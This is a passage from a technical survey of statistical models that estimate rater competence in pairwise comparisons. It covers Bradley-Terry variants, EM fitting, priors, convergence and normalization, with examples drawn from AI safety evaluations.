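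Jin and colleagues also object to flipping because it adds a second source of error to the noise that Bradley-Terry already assumes, and because it does not extend easily to tasks in which raters rank three or more items at once. The sensitivity model does extend to such rankings. Chen and colleagues had criticized an earlier model by Volkovs and Zemel because it could not distinguish random raters from reversed ones. That model measured rater quality by the variance of the noise, which cannot be negative. Allowing β to be negative removes this weakness.

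The choice of model has made little difference to rankings on existing human data. Shejole and colleagues found that Crowd-BT, HBTL and BoRaEM ranked items with accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on two crowdsourced datasets. But the larger dataset, in which people judged which of two faces was older, was a poor test. Its creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps, and those are the pairs on which the models differ.

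### Adding a preference for one side

None of these formulas takes account of where the items appear on the screen. To include a preference for one side, the analyst adds a term to the log-odds of choosing *i*:

log-odds = β*d* + *sx*

Here *x* is 1 if item *i* is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and *s* is the rater's preference for the left. A rater who always clicks left has a β of 0 and a very large *s*.

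Without this term, a side preference looks like low competence. For example, a rater with a β of 1 and an *s* of 2 who judges pairs with a gap of 1 chooses the higher-scoring item 95% of the time when it is on the left but only 27% when it is on the right. If the sides are balanced, that averages 61%, about the same as for a rater who tosses a coin on half of all comparisons. But this rater's choices clearly depend on the items, and including the side term recovers that information.

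*DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by users' choices between data analyses, adds a term for position preference to Bradley-Terry. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that a worker sometimes follows the scores and sometimes irrelevant features such as position. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses a more general model for AI judges. Each judge has a sensitivity and an overall tendency towards one answer, and further terms measure how the judges respond to changes such as swapping the answers or rewriting the grading instructions. Human studies could use the same terms to test two versions of the instructions, but they would need many more comparisons because a person usually just picks an answer, whereas an AI judge can report a probability for each choice.

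A constant term measures a side preference only if the data always list the left item first. If the software lists the winner first, a larger constant will make every recorded choice look more likely, whatever the rater did. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, modeled each of eight mental health experts with a constant and a sensitivity. The experts rated five answers to a question on separate sliders, and the researchers derived pairwise preferences from those ratings. The constant there reflects habits such as how an expert breaks ties, not a preference for left or right.

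### Adding information about the items

Raters may also favour a type of item. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) considers evaluators in hiring who prefer men when they compare a man with a woman. A similar term in a safety study could measure how strongly each rater favours refusals:

log-odds = *d* + θ(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)

Here *g* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer, and θ is the rater's preference for refusals.

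The term θ, which represents each rater's preference for refusals, can reveal differences between raters but not a bias they all share. Adding 1 to every rater's θ and subtracting 1 from the score of every refusal leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the average θ, usually at 0, and any shared preference for refusals becomes part of the safety scores. A preference for the left or right side is easier to separate from safety because the same item can appear on either side.

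*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) introduced Joint Annotator Modeling, which uses item features to predict the hidden true order of each pair. The log-odds that item *i* comes first are a weighted sum of the differences between the two items' features, such as length or the number of specific quantities in each answer. Each rater reports the true order or flips it, with their own flip probability. The method estimates the feature weights and flip probabilities together by expectation-maximization. In a test with six simulated raters whose true flip rates ran from 5% to 30%, every estimated flip rate was within three percentage points of the true one.

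This approach can predict the order of items that nobody has compared. But if longer answers tend to win, it can end up counting length as part of safety, and raters who favour length will look reliable.

Joint Annotator Modeling also treats close pairs differently from Crowd-BT. In Crowd-BT, each vote involves a new random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so even good raters disagree about close pairs. In Joint Annotator Modeling, all raters respond to the same hidden order, so two raters who each flip 10% of verdicts should agree 82% of the time on every pair, however close. Under Crowd-BT, two raters with an η of 0.9 each should agree only 52% of the time at a gap of 0.5. Joint Annotator Modeling can therefore count honest disagreement about close pairs as carelessness.

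### Letting competence vary by topic

Gupta and Narayanan's second version partly addresses this problem by sorting pairs into clusters with similar feature differences and giving each rater a separate flip rate in each cluster. When they combined five simple machine classifiers' predictions about how to order handwritten digits, the separate rates raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.7%.

The sensitivity model can vary in a similar way. Xu and colleagues tried the form

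β(*z*) = e^(*a* + *bz*)

Here *z* is the length of the question on a standardized logarithmic scale, and each judge has their own *a* and *b*. In a safety study, *z* could instead be 1 for questions about chemistry and 0 for all others. The exponential keeps β positive, so this form cannot describe a judge who is generally reliable but tends to prefer the worse response on one topic.

Some of their judges became more discerning on longer questions and others less, but no model moved more than one place in the ranking of 45 AI models. Xu and colleagues caution that longer questions may simply have been harder. Qian and colleagues likewise found that one value per judge was often enough, even when the judges assessed several aspects of quality. Those results come from AI judges on general tasks. Human specialists may differ much more between fields, since a virologist won't necessarily be good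 at judging malware.

Separate values also need more data, because dividing a rater's comparisons equally among four topics doubles the standard error of each β. Unless raters make hundreds of comparisons, two or three broad topics chosen in advance are better.

### Matching the model to the problem

| Suspected problem | Suitable model | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional lapses or random clicking | Guessing model, or flip model | Accuracy stops rising as pairs become easier |
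| Difficulty seeing small differences | Sensitivity model | Many errors on close pairs, almost none on very easy ones |
| Both lapses and weak discernment | Combined model with *q* and β | Slow improvement towards a ceiling below 100% |
| Choosing the worse item through malice or a misread instruction | Flip model with η free to fall below 0.5, or sensitivity model with negative β allowed | Accuracy well below 50% on easy gold pairs |
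| Preference for the left or right | Sensitivity model with a side term | Different verdicts when the same items swap sides |
| Preference for a type of answer, such as refusals | Bradley-Terry with an item-type term for each rater | Raters differ in how often they choose that type in similar pairs |
| Expertise in some topics only | Separate η or β for a few broad topics | Different accuracy across topics on gold pairs of similar difficulty |

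## Fitting scores and competence together by expectation-maximization

To fit any of these models, the analyst has to estimate the scores and the raters' competence together, because each estimate depends on the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at both and improves it in repeated rounds.

EM is a method for maximizing the likelihood of a set of estimates, which is the probability that the model gives to all the recorded verdicts. Analysts work with its logarithm because the log-likelihoods of separate verdicts add up. Maximizing this sum directly is awkward, so EM introduces a hidden variable that would make the problem easy if it were observed. The expectation step (E-step) uses the verdicts and the current estimates to work out what the hidden variable probably is. The maximization step (M-step) updates the estimates as if that answer were data. Dawid and Skene's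 method for clinicians works this way, with each patient's true class as the hidden variable.

### The guessing model

In BBQ, the hidden variable records whether each verdict was informed or a coin toss. If the analyst could see it, a rater's *q* would be the share of their verdicts that were informed.

Let *p* be the Bradley-Terry probability of the verdict that the rater actually gave. An informed verdict of this kind has probability *qp*, and a coin toss that lands the same way has probability (1 − *q*)/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the verdict was informed is

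γ = *qp* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)/2)

This is the E-step. In the M-step, the new *q* is the average of γ over all the rater's verdicts.

Suppose a rater's current *q* is 0.8 and they have judged ten pairs in which the favourite (the higher-scoring item) has a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.9. They chose the favourite eight times.

| Verdict | Number | *p* | Weight γ | Expected informed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
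| For the favourite | 8 | 0.9 | 0.878 | 7.02 |
| Against the favourite | 2 | 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.89 |

The expected number of informed verdicts is 7.91 out of ten, so the new *q* is 0.79. If the scores stay fixed, further rounds lower *q* towards 0.75, where the expected number of verdicts for the favourite is exactly eight out of ten. Each round removes only about a fifth of the remaining error, so it takes about 20 rounds to come within 0.001 of 0.75.

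The scores require a second hidden variable. Let λ = e^*r*, so that the Bradley-Terry probability becomes λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). BBQ treats each informed comparison as a race in which item *i* finishes at a random moment, at an average rate of λᵢ, and the first item to finish wins. Such races produce exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a race between *i* and *j* lasts 1/(λᵢ + λⱼ) on average. If the analyst could time the races, the best estimate of λᵢ would be the number of races that *i* won divided by the total time it spent racing. EM uses the expected values instead:

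new λᵢ = (weighted wins of *i*) / Σⱼ [(weighted comparisons of *i* with *j*) / (λᵢ + λⱼ)]

Each win and each comparison counts as γ rather than 1. When every γ equals 1, this is Zermelo's method for fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose that all ten verdicts in the example concern the same two items, with λ values of 9 and 1. The expected racing time is 7.91/10 = 0.791, so the new values are 7.02/0.791 = 8.88 and 0.89/0.791 = 1.12. The favourite's Bradley-Terry probability falls from 90% to 89%. The plain model would give all ten verdicts full weight and, with their 8–2 split, lower it to 80%. BBQ changes the scores less because it treats part of the disagreement as guessing.

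### The sensitivity model

The sensitivity model has no coin tosses, so BoRaEM uses a less intuitive hidden variable. Let *d* now be the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one, so *d* is negative when the rater chose the lower-scoring item. The log-likelihood of a verdict depends on the product *m* = β*d* in a way that gives no simple formula for the best β or scores.

A parabola would be much easier to maximize, and the Pólya-Gamma device supplies one. Nicholas Polson, James Scott and Jesse Windle introduced it in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012). It adds a positive random number ω to each verdict, with a distribution that makes the following equation exact:

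1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)) = average over ω of ½ e^(*m*/2 − ω*m*²/2)

For any single value of ω, the logarithm of the expression on the right is a parabola in *m*. Apart from a constant, it equals

−(ω/2) (*m* − 1/(2ω))²

This is a weighted least-squares problem. The fit tries to bring *m* close to a target of 1/(2ω), and ω sets the penalty for missing it. Scott and Sun (2013), in *Expectation-maximization for logistic regression*, used the device to build an EM algorithm for ordinary logistic regression, in which the E-step replaces ω by its expected value. In the notation used here, that value is

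ω = (B(*m*) − ½) / *m*

or ¼ when *m* is 0. Shejole and colleagues apply the same E-step to raters. With the scores fixed, the best β for a rater is then

β = ½ Σ*d* / Σω*d*²

where both sums run over the rater's verdicts.

Suppose a rater with a current β of 0.8 has judged ten pairs with a score gap of 2 and chosen the higher-scoring item eight times. Then *m* is 1.6 for those eight verdicts and −1.6 for the other two, and ω is 0.2075 for all ten. The sum of *d* is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12, and the sum of ω*d*² is 10 × 0.2075 × 4 = 8.30. The new β is half the first sum divided by the second, or 6/8.30 = 0.72. Further rounds bring β to 0.69, at which the model predicts 80% accuracy.

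Unlike BBQ's γ, ω does not measure trust. It is the same for an expected verdict and an equally surprising one. Trust enters through β, as the update for the score of item *k* shows:

*r*ₖ = Σωβ² (opponent's score ± 1/(2ωβ)) / Σωβ²

The sign is plus when *k* won and minus when it lost. Each verdict implies a position for *k* above or below its opponent, and the update averages these positions with weights of ωβ². If ω is the same, a verdict from a rater with a β of 0.8 has 16 times the weight of one from a rater with a β of 0.2. A negative β reverses the direction, so a win places *k* below its opponent.

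The opponents' scores are changing too, so BoRaEM solves these equations for all items at once. It alternates between updating β and the scores several times before recalculating ω. After each full round, it shifts the scores to average 0, rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, and adjusts every β so that the predictions stay the same.

### Fitting without hidden variables

Crowd-BT and HBTL optimize the likelihood directly. Chen and colleagues fix every rater's η and find the best scores with a standard optimization routine, then fix the scores and use another to find the best η values between 0 and 1. They repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

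At each step, Jin and colleagues instead calculate the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the scores and the competence parameters, and move each a short way uphill. The analyst must choose the learning rate, which scales the step. For the rater in the last example, the slope of the average log-likelihood at a β of 0.8 is −0.064. A learning rate of 0.1 would lower β only to 0.794, whereas BoRaEM's first update lowers it to 0.72. A larger rate would be faster here but could overshoot elsewhere.

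EM's main practical advantage is that it has no learning rate to tune. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* also contrasts EM's steady improvement with gradient-based fitting, which it says offers no guarantee of convergence. This contrast is too strong, because any alternating method that accepts only steps that improve the fit will also improve steadily. Crowd-BT failed to converge in the paper's experiments with only one or two raters, but those experiments used Google's simplified version rather than the original routine.

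EM can be slow, though there are ways to speed it up. Scott and Sun found that a version which also estimates the curvature of the likelihood usually needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds on logistic regression. For the plain Bradley-Terry model, a physicist's alternative to Zermelo's update is often much faster:

new λᵢ = Σⱼ [wins of *i* over *j* × λⱼ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wins of *j* over *i* / (λᵢ + λⱼ)]

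*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that this works reliably only if the program updates one item at a time and uses each new value immediately. Updating all the items at once can prevent convergence. BBQ could use the same formula with γ-weighted wins, since its M-step for the scores is a weighted Bradley-Terry problem.

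### Priors and the imaginary item

A rater who has made only a few comparisons can easily get an extreme estimate of β. A rater who chose the higher-scoring item every time would get an infinite estimate. A prior prevents this by adding an assumption about what raters are usually like.

BBQ uses a Beta(10, 2) prior for *q*. This affects the update as if each rater had given ten extra verdicts, nine known to be informed and one known to be a guess. In the worked example, the new *q* becomes (7.91 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.85 instead of 0.79. After many rounds with the scores fixed, *q* settles at 0.88 instead of 0.75.

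This prior makes spam raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose a rater clicks at random on 40 pairs, each with a *p* of 0.9, and picks the favourite exactly half the time. The best-fitting *q* is 0, but the prior raises it to 0.51. After 400 such pairs, the estimate would still be 0.18.

Unlike BBQ's prior, BoRaEM's prior pulls β toward 0. It is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it adds 1 to the denominator of the β update. The rater in the earlier example moves to 6/9.30 = 0.65 in the first round and eventually to 0.60, rather than 0.69. BoRaEM therefore treats a new rater's choices as random until there is evidence otherwise, whereas BBQ starts from the assumption that the rater is competent.

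The choice of prior can affect which item comes first. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* tested BBQ on judgments of compressed images by 40 raters, who averaged 38 comparisons each. The researchers repeatedly resampled the raters and checked whether BBQ still chose the item that ranked first in the full dataset. It did so 59% of the time with a Beta(200, 2) prior, which assumes that nearly all verdicts are informed, and 86% of the time with a Beta(10, 50) prior, which assumes that most are guesses. The ranking as a whole changed little, with a rank correlation with the full-data ranking (where 1 means identical order) of 0.91 under the first prior and 0.93 under the second.

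The model is worth fitting twice, once with a trusting prior and once with a sceptical one. If a rater's estimated competence differs greatly between the two fits, that rater has made too few comparisons to be judged.

Scores also need to be kept from becoming too extreme, and Chen and colleagues' imaginary item does this. Its effect depends on the weight given to its one win and one loss against each real item. Suppose an item has won all ten of its comparisons against opponents whose scores equal the imaginary item's. With a weight of 1, it has 11 wins and 1 loss, so its fitted score is log 11 = 2.4 above theirs. The gap is 4.6 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.7 with a weight of 10. Chen and colleagues report that Crowd-BT ranked items better than their baseline throughout this range of weights. The imaginary item's fixed score also sets the scale's zero point.

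BBQ's Gamma prior for λ has a shape of 5, which in effect adds four wins to each item, and a rate of 0.1, which only sets the overall scale of λ and doesn't affect the ranking. The four added wins matter little in the paper's datasets, where items average at least 70 comparisons, but in the example with two items and ten verdicts they would cut the favourite's probability to 69% in the first round. A safety study that ranks hundreds of single outputs, each with only a few comparisons, needs a weaker prior. BoRaEM's penalty on large scores is much lighter, with about a sixtieth of the weight of one comparison by a rater with a β of 0.8.

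Shrinking the scores also changes the competence estimates. If a rater picks the favourite 80% of the time and *p* is 0.9, the best-fitting *q* is 0.75. If a strong prior shrinks the score gap until *p* is 0.85, the best-fitting *q* rises to 0.86. The smaller gap implies that the pairs are harder, so even a competent rater would be expected to make more errors.

### Starting values and stopping rules

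With a flat prior, EM in BBQ cannot change a rater's *q* if it starts at 0 or 1. Starting at 1 makes every γ equal to 1, so the new *q* is also 1, however many obvious errors the rater has made. Similarly, a *q* that starts at 0 stays at 0. The Beta(10, 2) prior lets *q* change from either value, but a start strictly between 0 and 1 is safer.

BoRaEM has a similar problem. It starts every β at 0.8 and every score at 0. The published algorithm updates β first, but when all scores are equal, the formula for β gives 0/0, or 0 if it includes the prior. Once every β is 0, the scores stay at 0. A program must therefore update the scores before β in the first round.

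Crowd-BT normally starts every η at 1 and fits the scores first. Starting at 1 is safe because Crowd-BT's optimization routine does not use BBQ's update. Shejole and colleagues say that Crowd-BT requires gold pairs for its starting values, but Chen and colleagues recommend gold pairs only when spam raters and reversed raters may dominate. HBTL starts every score and every β at 1. These positive starting values build in the assumption that most raters do better than chance.

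Shejole and colleagues tried a range of starting values for BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT on the face-age dataset and found little effect on performance. But in each run all the raters started with the same value, so the results do not show what happens when some raters start out trusted much more than others, as they might after a gold-pair test.

Stopping rules also differ. BBQ stops when no item's *r* has changed by more than 0.0025 between rounds, which is 1 point on a scale that multiplies *r* by 400. BoRaEM stops when the average log-likelihood per verdict improves by less than 0.000001. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry*, a ready-made program that estimates each worker's skill and preference for the left side, runs for 100 rounds by default and has a tolerance of 0.00001.

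The estimates can be further from their final values than the size of the last step. In the BBQ example, the remaining error near the end is about four times the size of that step. BBQ's stopping rule also checks only the scores, although a rater's *q* may still be changing. An analyst who wants to estimate the raters' reliability should add a check on competence, tighten the tolerance, and confirm that the program did not stop because it reached its limit on rounds.

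### What the convergence guarantees cover

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why the fit improves. In each round, EM builds a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current estimates and lies on or below it everywhere else. Moving to that function's highest point therefore cannot lower the log-likelihood.

With a prior, the guarantee applies to the posterior, which is the likelihood multiplied by the prior, so the likelihood alone can fall. In the worked BBQ round, the Beta(10, 2) prior raises *q* from 0.80 to 0.85, and the log-likelihood drops from −5.02 to −5.05. The abstract's claim that the likelihood rises steadily is therefore true only with flat priors.

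Steady improvement also does not guarantee the best possible fit. *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) showed that under common conditions EM can settle only at stationary points, where the likelihood surface is flat. Such a point may be the highest peak, a lower peak, or a saddle, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. The point where BoRaEM can get stuck, with every β and every score at 0, is a saddle.

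The plain Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because its log-likelihood has a single peak. If the comparisons are strongly connected, Zermelo's method reaches that peak from any starting point. Scott and Sun's algorithm for logistic regression has a similar guarantee. Adding competence to the model removes this guarantee. In the sensitivity model, for example, the log-likelihood has a single peak in the scores if every β is fixed, and in β if the scores are fixed, but not when both can change.

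A small example shows how EM can end at the wrong peak. Suppose that ten raters judge the same 20 pairs. Six always choose the shorter answer and four always choose the longer one. Leaving priors aside, the guessing model has two peaks:

- The shorter answers are much better, the six raters have a *q* of 1, and the other four are guessing. The four raters' 80 verdicts then have a probability of ½ each.
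- The longer answers are much better, the four raters have a *q* of 1, and the other six are guessing. The six raters' 120 verdicts then have a probability of ½ each.

The first explanation has a likelihood 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times higher than the second. If all the raters start at a *q* of 0.8, EM converges to the first. If the four start at 0.9 and the six at 0.1, EM converges to the second, even though the likelihood rises in every round.

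*Statistical Inference with Local Optima* (2018) describes the usual precaution, which is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues argue that starting with trust in every rater is better than trying random starts, because it uses the fact that most raters are good. An analyst can do both, and should be suspicious if different starts produce different rankings. But the result with the highest likelihood is only the one that fits the votes best. If the four raters in the example were the only ones who had noticed the hazard, that result would give the wrong ranking.

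Stronger guarantees depend on good starting values. Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, prove that from a suitable start, EM reaches, with high probability, an estimate within about sampling error of the maximum-likelihood answer. Jin and colleagues prove a comparable result for HBTL, showing that the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until only sampling error remains. Their theorem requires starting values within a certain distance of the true scores and competences, which an analyst does not know. In their simulations, with 20 items and nine raters, the method converged at this rate, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

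BoRaEM's theorem has conditions that real studies do not meet. It concerns the least-squares problem in each M-step, which could again have several local optima because β and the scores are multiplied together. Under the theorem's conditions, every local optimum lies within a calculable distance of the best one. But the proof requires the weights ω to be almost equal, so it assumes that all scores lie within 0.1 of zero. The largest possible gap between two scores is then 0.2, and even an ideal rater would split no more unevenly than 55–45 on any pair. A comparison between a refusal and usable instructions for a weapon would be far outside this range. BoRaEM's own scores are also outside it, because the method rescales them to a standard deviation of 1.

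The theorem also requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. The face-age dataset has 4,091 raters and 9,150 items, which multiply to about 37 million, but only 250,249 comparisons. The formula also divides this product by the square of an error margin that must be below 0.002, which alone multiplies the required number of comparisons by more than 250,000.

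This assumption conflicts with another that the proof requires, that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. A rater who never repeats a pair can make at most 9,149 comparisons among 9,150 items without closing a loop. All the raters together could then make at most about 37 million comparisons, far fewer than the theorem requires.

Even if the theorem's conditions held, it would cover only the M-step within each round. Shejole and colleagues claim that the whole procedure converges to a stationary point, the same guarantee that BBQ has. Neither method provides a way to confirm that the result is the best fit.

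## The assumption of one shared scale

Most of the competence models described so far assume that all raters respond to the same item scores and differ only in how closely they follow them. These models cannot represent two careful experts who disagree about whether a missing warning is worse than a needless refusal. If raters differ in ways like this, even the best-fitting scores and competence values can mislead.

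### Every rater as a multiple of one row

In the sensitivity model, the log-odds that rater *s* prefers item *i* to item *j* are

βₛ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

The assumption is easiest to see in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where each entry is the rater's β times the item's score. Within a row, one item's entry minus another's is that rater's log-odds of choosing the first item over the second.

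| Rater | β | Item A (score 1.5) | Item B (score 0.5) | Item C (score −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Less discerning | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Every row is the careful rater's row multiplied by a single number. Such a table has rank one, and Shejole and colleagues base their convergence proof on this property. With 50 raters and 20 items, the table has 1,000 entries, but 50 values of β and 20 scores determine them all. The model can therefore predict a rater's choices on pairs the rater never saw. Those predictions fail if the rater's real preferences are not a multiple of the common row.

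Crowd-BT and BBQ make a similar assumption about probabilities. In both, a rater's probability of preferring item *i* differs from ½ by *q*(B(*d*) − ½), where *q* is 2η − 1 in Crowd-BT. A table of these differences, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, also has rank one.

### Three testable consequences

The first consequence is that the ratio between two raters' log-odds is the same on every pair. If one rater's β is twice another's, that rater's log-odds are always twice as large. When the less discerning rater picks the higher-scoring item 62% of the time, the other picks it 73% of the time, and 73% for the less discerning rater corresponds to 88% for the other. In Crowd-BT and BBQ, the constant ratio is instead between the distances of the raters' probabilities from 50%.

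Raters seldom judge the same pair often enough to test this assumption directly. An analyst can instead estimate each rater's β separately on two groups of pairs, such as chemistry and cybersecurity, and check whether the ratios between raters' β values stay the same. This test is weak for individual raters. With 40 comparisons per topic at a gap of 2, the β of a rater whose β is 1 would have to differ by about 0.7 between topics for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Comparing all the chemists with all the security specialists is more likely to reveal a real difference.

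The model also implies that competent raters rank items in the same order. Their votes may differ by chance, but no rater with a positive β has a lasting preference for a lower-scoring item. Suppose 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is 0.85 and every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A on any occasion. The same split would appear if 70% of raters always chose A and 30% always chose B. One vote from each rater on this pair cannot distinguish the two cases. If the raters judged the pair again, those who first chose B would switch to A 70% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Because raters may remember their first answer, new pairs that present the same contrast would be a better test.

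Bugakova and colleagues note that people who prefer a less popular document may be neither spammers nor malicious, but that models often treat their preferences as random outcomes. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) drops the shared order and gives each group of users its own Bradley-Terry scores. With two groups, the table of raters by items generally has rank two. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers the harder case where nobody knows which type of user made each choice. If two equally large groups had exactly opposite scores, every pair would split 50–50, and no amount of such data would reveal either group's scores. Recording who cast each vote avoids this problem.

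Another check on the shared order is to count loops, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Qian and colleagues do this for an AI judge. No set of scores can produce such preferences, but human votes can form loops by chance. A random clicker produces one on a quarter of all triples, and a rater with a β of 1 does so 13% of the time when neighbouring scores are 1 apart. In the sensitivity model, loops in the two directions are equally likely, so a clear excess in one direction is evidence against a single scale.

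Finally, the assumption implies that raters' errors are independent once the scores and competences are known. If two raters each pick the higher-scoring item 80% of the time on pairs with the same gap, both should pick the lower-scoring item on only 4% of those pairs. If both do so on 12%, they may share a bias or be copying from each other. This test cannot detect an error that most raters share, because the error will shift the fitted scores and look like the right answer. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors and shared biases to future work.

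### What the votes can determine

Even when the assumption holds, the votes do not fix the scores completely. Xu and colleagues prove exactly how much freedom remains. Suppose that at least two items have different scores, and that two sets of scores and β values give the same predictions for every rater on every pair. Then the second set must be related to the first by

new *r* = *ar* + *b*  
new β = β / *a*

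Here *b* can be any number and *a* any number except 0. The scores are therefore fixed only up to a shift (*b*), a scale (the size of *a*) and a sign (whether *a* is positive or negative).

A rater's predictions determine the products β(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), so any new scores that give the same predictions must be a stretched and shifted copy of the old ones. All the raters share the new scores, so the stretch must be the same for everyone. If all the items had equal scores, every rater would choose at random whatever their β, so the votes would contain no information about competence.

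With only one rater, rescaling the scores can offset any change in β, as Qian and colleagues point out. The sensitivity model can therefore measure a rater's competence only relative to other raters. HBTL and BoRaEM estimate β from plain votes, since across many pairs, how often each rater votes for the higher-scoring item shows how discerning that rater is compared with the others. Qian and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that their version of the parameter is meaningful only when judges report probabilities.

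In theory, Crowd-BT and BBQ don't have this freedom of scale, but they nearly do when the two items in every pair have similar scores. At a gap of 0.25, a rater with a *q* of 1 picks the higher-scoring item 56.2% of the time. Doubling the gap and halving *q* gives 56.1%, a difference too small for any ordinary study to detect.

### How normalization changes the numbers

To get a single answer, the analyst must add rules that fix the shift, scale and sign. These rules are called normalizations.

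HBTL, BoRaEM and the judge-aware model all fix the shift by making the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends this rule for the plain model because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores. Fixing one reference item at 0 instead adds that item's error to every other score, which doubles the total variance if the items are similar in quality and each pair has the same number of comparisons. The gaps between items are equally precise under both rules.

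The methods differ more in how they set the scale. Because BoRaEM fixes the spread of the scores, a rater's β depends on which items are in the study. If a second study used items twice as spread out, the same rater's β would double. BoRaEM's update formula also does not enforce the stated range of −1 to 1, so a discerning rater can get a β above 1. Jin and colleagues' algorithm recenters the scores after each step but does not rescale them, so the final scale depends partly on the starting values.

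Xu and colleagues' rule sets the geometric mean of the β values to 1, so a single spam rater can change everyone's estimate. Suppose ten raters have a β of 1 and an eleventh has a β of 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.66, so the rule divides every β by 0.66 and multiplies every score by 0.66. The β values of the ten normal raters rise to 1.52 and the spam rater's rises to 0.015, although nobody's behavior has changed. If the spam rater's estimate were 0.0001 instead, hardly any prediction would change, but the other ten β values would rise to 2.31. Setting the median β to 1 would avoid this problem, because one extreme rater barely affects a median.

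The effect is also large in real data. In Xu and colleagues' panel of eight AI judges, removing the weakest judge and applying the rule to the remaining seven would lower the highest β from 3.51 to 2.26, even if the ratios between their β values stayed the same.

Normalization can also make a method look more precise than it is. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, Xu and colleagues report confidence intervals about 5% narrower than the plain model's, averaging 0.264 against 0.278. They attribute this to better use of the data. But the scores of the 20 chatbots span only 1.31 in their model, against 1.93 in the plain one. As a share of each model's span, their intervals are wider, at 20% against 14%.

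The judge-aware model fixes the sign by requiring β to be positive, and BoRaEM relies on positive starting values. Shejole and colleagues report that starting at β or −β gives identical performance, which they attribute to the symmetry between the two signs. But under symmetry alone, starting at −β would reverse the ranking and turn an accuracy of 79% into 21%, so some further step must have set the direction. In a safety study, setting the direction with a few gold pairs is better than assuming that most raters do better than chance.

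### Reporting competence in a comparable form

Because β depends on the normalization, a study should report each rater's chance of picking the better item at a stated gap. The gap should be between two named items, such as a sound refusal and a copy with one usable dangerous detail added, because a gap of "1" means something different under each normalization. The table does this for the example with ten normal raters and one spam rater.

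| | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| β of a normal rater | 1 | 1.52 |
| β of the spam rater | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Gap between the two named items | 2 | 1.32 |
| Normal rater's chance of picking the better item | 88% | 88% |
| Spam rater's chance of picking the better item | 50.5% | 50.5% |

This form also allows comparisons between different kinds of model, but only with more than one gap, because the flip and sensitivity models can give the same chance at a moderate gap and different chances at a wide one. Reporting the chance at one moderate and one wide gap, with an interval around each, would show the difference. Raters from two separate studies can be compared this way only if both studies include the same named items.

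### Competence means conformity

In all these models, the "better" item is the one with the higher fitted score, and those scores come from the raters' own votes. Xu and colleagues warn that their parameter should be read as discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness". A high β shows that a rater's choices closely follow the fitted ranking, which may be wrong.

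Suppose nine generalists and one virologist judge the same 50 pairs. On 20 of them, the answer that looks safer contains a hazard that only the virologist recognizes. The virologist votes with the majority on 27 of the 30 ordinary pairs but on only 2 of these 20, and so agrees with it on 58% of all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry probability of the majority's choice is 0.9 on every pair, the guessing model without a prior gives the virologist a *q* of 0.2, which means it treats the most knowledgeable rater as guessing at random on 80% of comparisons. Adding more generalists would strengthen this conclusion.

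If a method's estimates of rater quality correlate with raters' agreement with the final ranking, that is weak evidence that the method works. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* reports that BBQ's estimates of rater quality, *q*, correlated with this agreement at 0.55 among 50 raters in screened data and at 0.72 among 62 raters in unscreened data. The paper presents this as validation, but BBQ estimates *q* from how well a rater's votes fit the ranking, so a positive correlation would appear even if the ranking were wrong. Only evidence from outside the votes can show whether the raters who agree with the ranking are correct.

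### Which raters break which assumptions

Besides random, position-biased and reversed raters, a study may include three other types. Coordinated raters agree on their answers in advance. Selective raters vote honestly except on certain items, such as one company's models. Raters with different principles sincerely apply another standard of harm.

The table shows which assumption each type breaks. It groups the competence models by whether they allow a rater to do worse than chance and leaves out extra terms for side or topic.

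| Type of rater | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, HBTL and BoRaEM | BBQ, judge-aware model and BT-σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All raters are equally competent | None | None |
| Position-biased | All raters are equally competent, and only the items affect the choice | Only the items affect the choice | Only the items affect the choice |
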